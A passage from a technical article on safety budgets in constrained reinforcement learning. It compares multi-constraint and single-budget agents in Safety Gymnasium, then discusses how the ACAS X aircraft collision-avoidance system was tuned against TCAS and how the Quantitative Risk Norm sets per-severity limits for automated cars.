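| 0, 15, 0 | 1.49 | 3.67 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 15 | 4.18 | 4.15 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 2.71 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 7.40 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 0, 25, 0 | 2.17 | 3.38 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.99 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 7.53 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| 15, 0, 15 | 9.55 | 7.77 | 5.23 | 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 | 19.25 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |
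| 5, 5, 5 | 5.24 | 2.82 | 1.42 | 0.22 | 1.41 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 10.55 | 6.26 | 3.41 | 0.40 | 2.84 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 | 12.45 | 6.55 | 0.82 | 5.92 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 16.36 | 27.85 | 13.72 | 2.19 | 14.25 |

When all budgets start at zero, raising the hazard budget to 25 more than doubles the time the car spends in hazards and barely affects the vases. Raising the vase-velocity budget to 25 triples vase velocity. The car rarely touches vases, so it doesn't use a larger contact budget. Raising the hazard and velocity budgets together increases the return (the total reward of an episode) far more than raising either one alone, presumably because shortcuts often pass both hazards and vases.

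The separate budgets influence the agent's behavior, but they don't always hold. When the hazard budget is 0, the car is still in hazards for an average of 1.4 to 2.7 steps per episode. If the budgets are treated as a table of ceilings, every row with a zero in it fails. Budgets of zero may be impossible to meet on such a crowded floor, and setting three of them at once seems to harm the driving. With budgets of 5, the agent earns a much higher return at no higher total cost.

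In every row, the three components add up to slightly more than the total, and the difference is always close to the figure for vase contact. This is expected if the benchmark counts each unsafe step once and a vase that the car touches is nearly always moving too. Contact and velocity would then both record the same accident, and a strict limit on contact also restrains velocity. With hazard and velocity budgets of 25, vase velocity is 14.25 when the contact budget is 25 and 6.76 when it is 0.

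In the last row, each component is well within its own budget of 25, but the total is 27.85, above the benchmark's limit. The agent still meets its constraints, because three budgets of 25 allow a total of up to 75. This trained policy is inside the rectangle of separate ceilings but outside the triangle allowed by a limit on the sum. A designer who also needs to keep the total within 25 can choose three budgets that add up to 25 or add a fourth constraint on the total.

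### The comparison with a single budget

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a single-budget agent by the same method, with one running count, one cost critic and one multiplier for the combined cost. They compared it with the multi-constraint agent on three tasks. In CarButton2 the separate costs are for wrong buttons, gremlins and hazards, and in CarPush2 they are for hazards and pillars.

| Task | One budget of 25 | A budget of 15 for each component |
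|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | return 12.5 at cost 17.2 | return 14.15 at cost 12.45 |
| CarButton2 | return 4.7 at cost 16.0 | return 5.64 at cost 16.86 |
| CarPush2 | return 5.3 at cost 12.4 | return 5.16 at cost 9.42 |

On CarGoal2, the multi-constraint agent earns 13% more reward than the single-budget agent and incurs 28% less cost, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for either measure. On CarButton2 it earns more reward at about the same cost, and on CarPush2 it earns about the same reward at less cost. Both agents trained for the same number of steps. Splitting the cost therefore didn't reduce the reward or require more experience, which counters one practical argument for a single budget, at least for two or three costs of similar size.

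At stricter settings on CarGoal2, the advantage mostly disappears. The single-budget agent gets a reward of 9.8 at a cost of 7.0 with a budget of 15, while the multi-constraint agent gets 10.55 at a cost of 6.26 with budgets of 10. With budgets of 5, the single-budget agent gets 5.7 at a cost of 3.6, and the multi-constraint agent gets 5.24 at a cost of 2.82.

The source of the advantage is also unclear. The multi-constraint agent has three limits, but it also receives three running counts and learns from three critics, which predict the costs separately. It may drive better because it has more information about what it has done, rather than because its limits are separate. An agent with the same counts and critics but one limit on the total would distinguish the two explanations, but Moghimi and Ávila Pires didn't train one.

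The multi-constraint agent also does not have the highest reward in their tables. A single-budget agent that they trained to keep its average cost below 15 received a reward of 18.1 on CarGoal2. Its average cost was 22.1, above its target but still under the benchmark's limit. That margin is thin, because the confidence interval for the cost extends to almost 28.

A breakdown of the single-budget agent's cost of 17.2 would be the most useful figure for the question of tiers. If most of that cost came from vases, the agent was offsetting one kind of accident with another, which separate budgets prevent. The comparison gives only the total, so we can't tell whether this happened.

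### Limits on the average and limits on the excess

The same experiments tested the other common complaint about cost budgets, that an average can hide very bad episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared their single-budget agent with an otherwise identical agent that limits average cost. They used CarGoal1, an easier task, with a budget of 25. The last two rows of this table show agents trained only with that budget, without random starting budgets.

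| Agent | Return | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the average | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Limit on the excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Limit on the average, one budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Limit on the excess, one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The first agent meets the benchmark's requirement, with an average cost of 24.4 per episode. But its cost exceeds 25 in 36.4% of episodes and averages 46 in those, so it must average about 12 in the rest. Its expected excess over 25 is 0.364 × 21, or 7.6 per episode, compared with 0.6 for the agent with a limit on the excess.

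That improvement reduces the second agent's return by only 2%. The returns of the two agents trained with one budget, however, differ by 18%. The limit on the excess allows none at all, but the second agent still exceeds the budget in about one episode in eleven. On the harder CarGoal2, the single-budget agent with an average cost of 17.2 exceeds the budget in a fifth of its episodes.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* why costs tend to bunch in this way. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position over the next steps, so one accident leads to others. As a result, most episodes have low costs and a few have very high ones.

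The average hides bad episodes even when the cost doesn't mix different harms. In Safety Gym's version of CarGoal1, for example, only hazards carry a cost. On a task with two kinds of cost, hiding bad episodes and mixing harms can each occur without the other. Suppose a designer wants at most 15 hazard steps and 10 vase steps per episode, or 25 in total, and that no step counts as both.

| Behaviour | Average total within 25 | Every episode within 25 | Average of each kind within its budget |
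|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hazard and 10 vase steps in every episode | yes | yes | yes |
| 75 hazard and 50 vase steps in every fifth episode, none in the others | yes | no | yes |
| 25 vase steps in every episode, no hazard steps | yes | yes | no |

The second robot stays within both separate budgets on average but still has episodes with 125 unsafe steps, so splitting the cost doesn't fix the problem with averages. The third robot never has a bad episode when judged by total cost, but it hits vases two and a half times as often as the designer wanted, which a limit on the total excess doesn't rule out.

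The multi-constraint agent's rule limits the excess cost of each kind separately, so it would rule out both robots. The argument that splitting the cost doesn't by itself solve the problem rests on this arithmetic. Moghimi and Ávila Pires didn't train an agent with split costs and limits only on their averages, and they don't report how often their multi-constraint agent exceeds its cost budgets.

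The choice between the two kinds of limit matters much less for the rarest and worst harms. If the budget is 0, every event counts as excess, so limiting the expected excess is the same as limiting the expected number of events, which a ceiling of one catastrophe in a billion hours already does. Limits on the excess are most useful for harms that are tolerable in small amounts, such as minor events in aviation, where twenty in one flight would be far worse than one in each of twenty flights.

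With a budget of 0, the tolerance of one millionth sets an average limit of one unsafe step per million episodes. On CarGoal1 the agent averaged 1.5 unsafe steps per episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose the tolerance to help training, not as a safety target, but a designer who put a real ceiling, such as one of aviation's, into the same formula could miss it by as much.

### Kinds of contact and grades of harm

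The cost components in these tasks are kinds of contact, and the benchmark doesn't grade them by severity. A step inside a painted circle adds 1 to the cost, and so does a collision with a gremlin. A designer could treat gremlins as people and give them a much smaller budget, but nothing in the simulation is injured or destroyed. The budgets in the experiment lie between 0 and 25, whereas aviation's ceilings span a factor of a million. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent could keep to a very small budget for one harm and a large one for another.

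The tests are too short to check a very small budget. 1,000 episodes without a certain kind of accident show only that its probability is below about 0.3% per episode, by the same calculation as for flying hours.

Newer benchmarks don't necessarily separate the costs. CRAX has eight tasks, including a humanoid walking under a low ceiling and a robot arm reaching around hazards, and Tomilin and colleagues give each task one cost and a threshold of 25. In the goal task, the cost is the sum of a term for hitting solid obstacles and a term that grows as the robot moves deeper into a hazard zone. In another task, a two-legged walker adds to its cost by stepping into hazard zones and adds an extra amount to the same total by falling over, even though a fall is more serious than a misstep.

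CRAX could still make rare accidents easier to study, because it runs far faster than Safety Gymnasium. On two tasks it simulates around a million steps per second. At that speed, it could simulate about 86 million 1,000-step episodes in a day. If none of them contained an accident, that would put the probability of an accident in simulation below about 3.5×10⁻⁸ per episode. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy on 128 episodes. That is enough to estimate an average cost, but it could miss an accident that happens once in a hundred episodes.

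## ACAS X: an aircraft system optimised on one cost and judged on several measures

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its designers combined near collisions, alerts and changes of advice into one weighted cost, then compared the resulting system with an older one on each kind of event separately. Using a single cost is rare in this field, where engineers usually set separate limits.

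The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is compulsory on large airliners worldwide. It is the last protection when air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, if one comes too close, tells the pilots to climb, descend, level off or limit their vertical speed. Its logic is a large collection of hand-written rules. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable*, report that a few changes to these rules took nearly six years to develop and validate. They also found that more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations. The FAA began formal research on a successor in 2009.

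### How the computer works out the advice

ACAS X treats an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. Five variables describe the situation: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they could meet horizontally, and the advice already on display. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how a computer finds the best advice by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision.

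A toy version has only a few altitude levels, and the other aircraft stays on one of them. Ending on that level has a cost of 1, and each step with an advisory has a cost of 0.01. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays on its level with probability 0.6 and drifts one level up or down with probability 0.2 each. With a climb advisory, it stays with probability 0.2, rises one level with probability 0.7 and rises two with probability 0.1. A descend advisory has the same probabilities in the other direction.

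| Situation | Expected cost without advice | Expected cost of "climb" |
|---|---|---|
| One step left, same level | 0.6 | 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21 |
| One step left, one level above | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Two steps left, same level | 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.13 | 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.059 |

The calculation for two steps left uses the lowest costs for one step left, so it assumes good advice later. The real problem has up to 10 million states, but a desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes, producing a table of expected costs. Once a second, the onboard equipment looks up the current situation in the table and picks the advice with the lowest expected cost, allowing for uncertainty about where the aircraft are.

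ACAS X plans with a known model. Engineers supply the probabilities for how aircraft move and pilots respond, and the computer uses dynamic programming to calculate the best advice without trial and error. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* classes dynamic programming as a reinforcement learning method, and both do aim to maximise a total reward. But the robots in Safety Gymnasium have to discover the consequences of their actions by acting. With ACAS X, the trial and error comes afterwards, when engineers change the cost and test the new table.

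### The cost terms

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A system that minimised only these events would alert constantly. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) warn that excessive alerts make flying less efficient, lead pilots to disregard the advice and can cause collisions with other aircraft nearby. To limit alerts, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) had already proposed a cost that balances them against collisions, in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*. The designers later added dozens of other rewards and penalties, according to Lepird (2015) in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*.

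A Flight Safety Foundation article (2014) gives example values from Michael Castle, an engineer who advised the FAA on the project. It gives no figures for strengthened or reversed advice. Holland and colleagues list both among the penalties but give no figures either.

| Event | Value |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | −1 |
| Alert | −0.01 |
| Clear of conflict (the end of an alert) | +0.0001 |
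| Strengthened advice, such as a faster climb | Penalty, no figure |
| Reversed advice, such as "descend" after "climb" | Penalty, no figure |

With these values, one near collision counts as much as 100 alerts. Ignoring the smaller terms, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. If advice would cut that probability from 3% to 0.5%, the expected cost falls from 0.03 to 0.015, including 0.01 for the alert, so the system alerts the pilots. If advice would cut the probability from 1.2% to 0.5%, the expected cost would rise from 0.012 to 0.015, so the system does not alert them.

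Castle compared adjusting the system to tuning a radio, and said engineers can change the relative weights until it behaves as they want. They can do this without believing that a near collision is exactly 100 times as bad as an alert.

### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues tuned the system in a loop:

1. Engineers set the penalties and rewards.
2. A computer calculates the table of advice.
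3. Engineers simulate ACAS X and TCAS in the same encounters. They estimate collision risk from millions of encounters generated by a model of US airspace, which is based on nine months of radar data. For alerts, they replay more than 100,000 real encounters.
4. They compare the two systems on measures of safety, disruption to normal traffic and acceptability to pilots. The requirement is that ACAS X be at least as good as TCAS on every measure.
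5. They rank the shortcomings, work out which cost terms affect them, change those terms or add new ones, and start again.

The team went through this loop nine times in fifteen months. All nine versions had a much lower collision risk than TCAS, but the first reversed its advice nearly five times as often. In one simulated encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter. No benefit elsewhere can outweigh an infinite penalty, so this term limits further reversals to zero within the single cost.

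The first three versions also produced fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt traffic the most. The team responded by raising the penalty for alerts in general and adding one that grows with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. Later versions replaced many of these instructions with milder ones, such as levelling off.

Each of these early versions was the computer's best solution for the cost it was given. The engineers noticed the faults because they counted reversals and disruptive alerts separately. An interim version described by Kochenderfer and colleagues had a similar problem. It cut alerts by 40% overall, but it issued 38% more than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways because the model did not represent such approaches. Smith (2013) then worked on tuning ACAS X for these approaches in *Collision Avoidance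 System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*.

### Results against TCAS

If TCAS's rate is the ceiling for each measure, the results of the ninth version can be written as utilisations:

| Measure | Change from TCAS | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | −59% | 0.41 |
| All alerts | −59% | 0.41 |
| Disruptive alerts | −28% | 0.72 |
| Reversals | −65% | 0.35 |
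| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | −53% | 0.47 |
| Strengthened advice | +6% | 1.06 |

Collision risk here is the number of near collisions with a system divided by the number without it. It fell from 3.60% with TCAS to 1.48% with ACAS X. Disruptive alerts are those that require a corrective climb or descent. The figures come from the paper's abstract and summary table. Elsewhere, the paper reports reductions of 50% in all alerts and 68% in reversals.

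One measure exceeds its ceiling, so by the team's rule this version should have failed. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X begins with the mildest advice that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often begins with a climb or descent and weakens it later. In the same simulations, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, and ACAS X 14 times. This difference is a good reason to tolerate a few more strengthened advisories, but it means the requirement left room for judgement.

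The team also divided near collisions into those that the system failed to prevent and those that it caused, which would not have happened without its advice. The first kind fell by 66% and the second by 50%. A system could lower the total by preventing many near collisions while causing more than before, and a cost of 1 for every near collision would not reveal the increase.

### Asking experts which design they prefer

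Lepird tried to make the tuning more systematic, which meant adjusting eight penalties and judging the results on twelve measures of performance. Testing one set of penalties took about 20 minutes on 512 computers, too long to test thousands of sets. Lepird therefore used a surrogate model, a quick approximation fitted to the results so far, to choose which set to test next.

This search also needed a single number to maximise. Lepird considered optimising one measure and setting limits on the others, much as a CMDP does. But nobody knew at the outset which limits were appropriate, and the penalties affected performance in ways too complex to turn into constraints. TCAS's rates could have served as limits, but they would not have determined which of the designs that beat TCAS was best.

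Lepird instead scored each measure against a target, multiplied each score by a weight and added the results. These weights apply to the finished system's performance, whereas the penalties in the Markov decision process apply to single events during an encounter.

Such weights can be far from what an expert wants when they are chosen by intuition. In a small test with two measures, Lepird began with a weight of 0.99 for near collisions and 0.01 for alerts. With these weights, the search put too much emphasis on safety and too little on reducing nuisance alerts. An expert compared pairs of designs and chose the better one in each, and an algorithm inferred the weights that best explained the choices. These were 0.508 for near collisions and 0.492 for alerts. The weights apply to scores relative to targets, so their near equality does not mean that the expert considered an alert as bad as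 a near collision.

In the full project, Lepird showed five designs to the FAA, a European air traffic research programme, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. These groups wanted improvements in three of the twelve measures and were willing to give up some performance in two others. After the algorithm adjusted the weights, all three improved, one only slightly, and the other two barely changed. The test had no control group, since the second search started where the first ended.

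Lepird also studied traffic alerts, which warn pilots about a nearby aircraft before any instruction to manoeuvre. This search used no weights and looked for all the best compromises between the number of warnings and the number of "surprise" instructions, which came without adequate warning. With as many warnings as TCAS, ACAS X would have had about three times as many surprise instructions. Changing the thresholds could not solve this, because the fault was in the rule that used them. The rule required two conditions to hold together, and Lepird changed it so that either was enough. The new version gave 1,056 warnings to TCAS's 1,224, and both systems had 13 surprise instructions. A search with a weighted sum would have returned the best design under the old rule, but might not have revealed that the rule was the problem.

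### A training objective and an acceptance test

No single budget can reproduce a table of ceilings, but a designer can still use a single cost to find a policy that meets all the ceilings, as long as some choice of weights leads to one. Skalse and Abate observe that any given deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, which suggests that this is often possible. Finding the weights is difficult, and the ACAS X team did it by testing each result on separate measures and correcting the cost.

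The cost was therefore a training objective (strictly, a planning objective), and the comparison with TCAS was an acceptance test. An objective has to be a number that a computer can optimise, and its weights can be wrong as long as someone corrects them. An acceptance test does not have to guide a search, so it can keep every kind of harm separate.

An outsider can also run an acceptance test without knowing the weights. This is useful for ACAS X because, as Stroeve notes, its published standard omits the decision process and reward function behind the tables. Lepird likewise withheld the names of the twelve measures to avoid putting the sponsor's priorities "on public trial".

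Separate measures give much less protection if the tests make the same simplifications as the design process. Tests usually allowed for altimeter errors by simulating an encounter without them and then adding a random error to the final vertical distance. But a wrong altitude can also change the advice that ACAS X gives. In one of Stroeve's simulated encounters, ACAS X had accurate readings and changed a descent to a climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart. With small sensor errors, it advised a faster descent, and a near collision followed.

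Stroeve simulated the altimeter errors during the encounter and compared the results with the usual method. In encounters with horizontal turns, the estimated probability of a near collision rose by 63% for ACAS X and 5.6% for TCAS. In encounters that also had changes of vertical speed, it rose by 10% and 5.8%. Stroeve suggests that engineers may have tuned ACAS X too closely to the simplified simulations, and argues that regulators should test such systems with sufficiently independent methods. Pilots' responses mattered even more than the choice between the two systems.

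The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes a separate European test that used encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires three billion hours without an event, so the test covered ten times that number, but simulated hours are only as informative as the model that generates them. The European model was adapted from the American one with European radar data, and Stroeve notes that the validation still used the simplified treatment of altimeter errors.

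### Standards and use up to 2026

ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on large aircraft, has had an industry standard since September 2018. The International Federation of Airworthiness dates its inclusion in international aviation standards to November 2022. The FAA approved a technical standard for the equipment in February 2020 and stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022. European rules have allowed airlines to use ACAS Xa instead of the current version of TCAS since March 2025, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*.

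Airlines were still not using ACAS Xa in June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The International Federation of Airworthiness describes it as already in service, but AIN's account is more consistent with FAA slides that list no certifications or applications. US rules require the system only on entirely new aircraft types, so one manufacturer expected airlines to adopt it between 2035 and 2040, according to AIN. A more recent estimate of its benefits, from The Air Current, is a 65% reduction in nuisance alerts but only a 20% reduction in collision risk, about a third of the risk reduction estimated in 2013.

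In January 2025, an airliner and a helicopter collided near Washington at an altitude where TCAS does not issue instructions, killing 67 people. ACAS X has a similar cut-off, which is a fixed rule outside the cost table, so changing the penalty for a near collision would make no difference there. US accident investigators have recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on existing aircraft that now need TCAS and study whether it can safely lower the cut-off. Congress may speed up adoption of ACAS X. In June 2026, the House and Senate were still negotiating over two bills that dealt with the system.

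### Agents with many kinds of harm

The ACAS X designers had a reference value for every measure from TCAS, along with years of recorded alerts. Other designers may lack these advantages. A company building the first delivery robot of its kind would have to decide for itself how many scuffed walls and injuries are acceptable. It would also need a realistic simulation of how people move around an office, including how they react to the robot.

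They could also recalculate the best policy in minutes after changing a penalty. An agent that learns by trial and error needs a new training run after each change, and the outcome depends partly on chance. If injuries fall after the designer changes the weights, the designer has to repeat the training several times to know whether the new weights caused the improvement.

The search also becomes harder as the number of penalties grows. Trying three values for each of Lepird's eight penalties would mean 6,561 designs, or 91 days of testing at 20 minutes each. Twenty penalties would mean about 3.5 billion designs, which would take more than 130,000 years to test. Surrogate models and expert judgement avoid the need to test every combination, but they must also account for more interactions between the terms. Algorithms that adjust the weights during training could do some of this tuning, provided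 that someone has set the ceilings.

An acceptance test also misses harms that nobody thought to measure. Stroeve simulated two drones converging at 45 degrees, with one or both following guidance from ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. In some runs, the drones kept pushing each other off course and never passed. They stayed more than a kilometre apart, so a count of near collisions would not have included these runs.

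## The Quantitative Risk Norm: a frequency budget for each class of injury

Developers of automated cars have no earlier system like TCAS to take their limits from, so somebody has to decide how often a car without a human driver may hurt people. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes making that decision before anyone designs the car. The norm is a table that sets a strict limit on the total frequency of each severity class, which the paper calls a "consequence class".

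Warg and colleagues illustrate the norm with six classes. Three cover injuries, from light to fatal. The other three cover events that hurt nobody, such as frightening a pedestrian, forcing another driver into an emergency manoeuvre or denting a bumper. They don't propose a maximum frequency for any class, but they say the figures must be acceptable to society and to customers, and consistent with the state of the art. They expect some people to object to a document that states how many deaths per hour of driving are allowed. They answer that existing standards already imply such figures.

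### A car that chooses its own dangers

Engineers normally assess car electronics with the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard. They list the ways a function can malfunction and the driving situations in which this could cause an accident, then grade each combination for severity, exposure and controllability, the scores Krisper criticised. Warg and colleagues argue that this method doesn't suit a car that makes its own driving decisions.

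Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s², about half of what a car can manage on dry asphalt. For a car with a human driver, engineers estimate exposure, which here means how often the driver would need to brake harder than that. An automated car can respond to the fault by driving more slowly and leaving larger gaps, so weak brakes are not necessarily a hazard. Even when its brakes work, how often it needs to brake hard depends on how it drives. If its developers program it to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it will very rarely get into situations that require much more than 4 m/s². An exposure figure chosen at the start would therefore assume part of what the analysis is supposed to establish. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises the same doubt about a study that took its exposure figures from experienced human drivers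 on a prescribed route.

The list of driving situations is also practically endless, so nobody can show that it is complete. The analysis uses one frequency everywhere for conditions such as snow or pedestrians running into the road, although their frequency varies by season and place and the car could look up local data.

The norm avoids these problems by limiting outcomes. The ceiling on deaths is the same whether the car prevents them with better sensors, stronger brakes or lower speeds. The ceiling also covers deaths from every cause, including broken hardware, programming mistakes and sensors that fail to detect a cyclist. Aviation's ceilings exclude programming mistakes, which are handled through development assurance. Covering every cause makes the norm more complete but harder to verify.

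### Incident types

Engineers can't design a car to avoid moderate injuries as such. They can design it to avoid hitting a cyclist at more than 10 km/h. Warg and colleagues therefore divide everything that could go wrong into incident types, each of which may cause harm in several severity classes. In their example, three types involve people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists:

- The car comes within a metre of someone at more than 10 km/h without touching them. This counts towards two of the classes without injuries.
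- The car hits someone at less than 10 km/h, which causes a light or a moderate injury.
- The car hits someone at between 10 and 70 km/h, which may also kill them.

Let $f_k$ be the frequency of incident type $k$ and $a_{jk}$ the share of those incidents that cause harm of class $j$. With $n$ incident types, and a ceiling $F_j$ for class $j$, a car fulfils the norm if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_{jk}f_k<F_j\quad\text{for every class } j .$$

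Unlike aviation's per-condition ceilings, this sum includes every incident type, so a developer who split one type into two would gain no extra allowance.

The incident types must not overlap, and together they must cover every conceivable incident, but developers can choose how finely to divide them. Separate types for collisions at 17 and 19 km/h would probably be too fine, but a boundary at 10 km/h makes sense if severe injuries become much more likely above it. The car must also be able to use the distinction. Warg and colleagues see no point in a separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia, because no camera could recognise them. Each incident type then receives a maximum frequency, which becomes a safety goal for the engineers.

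### A worked example

Warg and colleagues suppose that 70% of slow collisions, those below 10 km/h, cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. These figures are invented for illustration, as are all the others in this example. Fast collisions cause light injuries in 10% of cases, moderate injuries in 70% and deaths in 20%. A proposed design has 1,000 slow and 100 fast collisions per billion hours of driving.

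| Class | From slow collisions | From fast collisions | Total per billion hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light injury | 700 | 10 | 710 | 1,000 |
| Moderate injury | 300 | 70 | 370 | 400 |
| Death | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The design meets the ceilings for light and moderate injuries but causes twice the permitted number of deaths. Slow collisions kill nobody, so the developer has to cut the limit on fast collisions from 100 to below 50. The original design would have met a single budget of 1,410 casualties of any kind, the sum of the three ceilings, because it causes only 1,100.

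Another design has 1,400 slow and 40 fast collisions. The car causes 984 light injuries and 8 deaths, both within their ceilings, but its 448 moderate injuries exceed theirs. Fast collisions cause only 28 of these, so eliminating them would leave 420, which is still too many. This time the developer has to cut slow collisions, to below 1,240 if fast ones stay at 40.

### The norm as a CMDP

To translate the norm into a CMDP, let an episode be one hour of driving, and let each incident add 1 to the cost for its type. The expected totals $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are then the frequencies of slow and fast collisions under policy $\pi$. The shares form a contribution matrix, with a row for each severity class and a column for each incident type:

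$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1\\0.3&0.7\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}J_1(\pi)\\J_2(\pi)\end{pmatrix}\le\begin{pmatrix}1000\\400\\10\end{pmatrix}\times10^{-9}.$$

The agent maximises its reward, such as the number of trips it completes, subject to these three budgets.

Each row is a weighted sum, like the single budgets that failed to reproduce the aviation table, but its weights are probabilities that researchers can estimate from crash statistics. Each row covers only one grade of harm, so nobody has to decide how many light injuries are as bad as a death.

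The budgets allow an agent more policies than the safety goals would. Suppose a developer sets safety goals of at most 1,200 slow collisions and 45 fast ones per billion hours, which fulfil the norm. A policy with 1,300 slow and 10 fast collisions breaks the first goal, but it meets all three class budgets because it causes only 911 light injuries, 397 moderate ones and 2 deaths. Training with those budgets can find this policy if it earns more reward.

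A fixed matrix can also underestimate the harm, because the agent's driving can change the shares. Suppose fast collisions kill 5% of victims below 40 km/h and 50% above it. The 20% in the matrix is right if two-thirds of fast collisions happen below 40 km/h. But an agent that learns to brake late might have all its fast collisions above that speed. With 45 fast collisions per billion hours, it would cause 22.5 deaths, while the cost would still be based on 9. In a simulator, the developer can avoid this by calculating the cost from the actual speed of each impact.

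### When the victims are all children

Warg and colleagues point out that defining incident types is partly an ethical decision. If engineers found it harder to avoid children than adults, they could assign the whole permitted frequency of deaths to collisions with children. The car would meet the norm and might kill far fewer people than human drivers do, but Warg and colleagues think hardly anyone would accept it.

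A trained agent could arrive at this allocation without anyone choosing it. Suppose an early policy kills 10 adults and 10 children per billion hours, and the budget is 10 deaths. Children are smaller and more often hidden behind parked cars, so the agent must give up more reward to save a child than to save an adult. The multiplier puts the same penalty on every death, so the agent first prevents the deaths that require giving up the least reward. It might save all 10 adults and then stop, because it has met the budget. The remaining victims are all children, but the class has the same utilisation as under a policy that kills five adults and five children.

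Severity classes can't prevent this, however many there are, because both policies cause the same number of deaths. The safety goals could, because each incident type has its own limit, and incident types can distinguish children from adults. A CMDP that sets budgets only by severity class loses that protection unless the designer adds a cost for collisions with children and a separate, smaller budget for their deaths.

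Doing this for every group that might need protection would require many more budgets. Three severity classes and five groups would need fifteen, and the groups overlap, since a cyclist may also be a child. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, notes that developers can also limit the risk in particular situations, although the norm applies mainly to a whole fleet. A limit on the risk outside schools would protect children without requiring the car to recognise them.

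### A pedestrian in front and a car behind

Precautionary safety is a method for turning the norm's hourly frequency limits into driving decisions, for example how fast to pass a row of parked vehicles. The car combines data on its brakes, its sensors and the road with statistics on rare events, such as how often people step out. From these it estimates the probability of each kind of accident, and it drives so that the expected frequencies stay within the norm.

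*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) converts a frequency budget into an acceptable probability of hitting a pedestrian. It bases the acceptable time between accidents on Swedish injury data and sets a separate figure for each range of impact speeds, because speed largely determines how bad the injury is. The highest acceptable probability of a collision per encounter is the average time between encounters divided by the permitted time between accidents. As an invented example, if a pedestrian steps out once every 100 hours and the norm permits one impact every 10 million hours, that probability is 1 in 100,000.

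Preventing one accident can make another more likely. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) simulates an automated car with a jaywalking pedestrian in front of it and another car behind. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but may cause a rear-end collision. Using criteria with several levels of injury risk improved safety in the simulations, although the paper's abstract doesn't report by how much.

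*A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, a poster by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues on the same pair of accidents, plots for each braking strength the highest speed at which the car still fulfils the norm. With no car behind, the automated car may brake harder, which makes it better at avoiding jaywalkers.

An example suggests why several injury levels could help. Ignoring reaction time, if a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car can stop in about 12 metres by braking at 8 m/s². If it brakes at 4 m/s² to avoid being hit from behind, it hits the pedestrian at about 31 km/h. A criterion that only counts collisions treats this the same as a rear-end collision that gives someone a sore neck. With a separate frequency limit for each injury level, the car can risk a sore neck more often than a pedestrian's death.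 At 36 km/h, it could stop in 12.5 metres even with the gentler braking, so driving more slowly avoids the dilemma.

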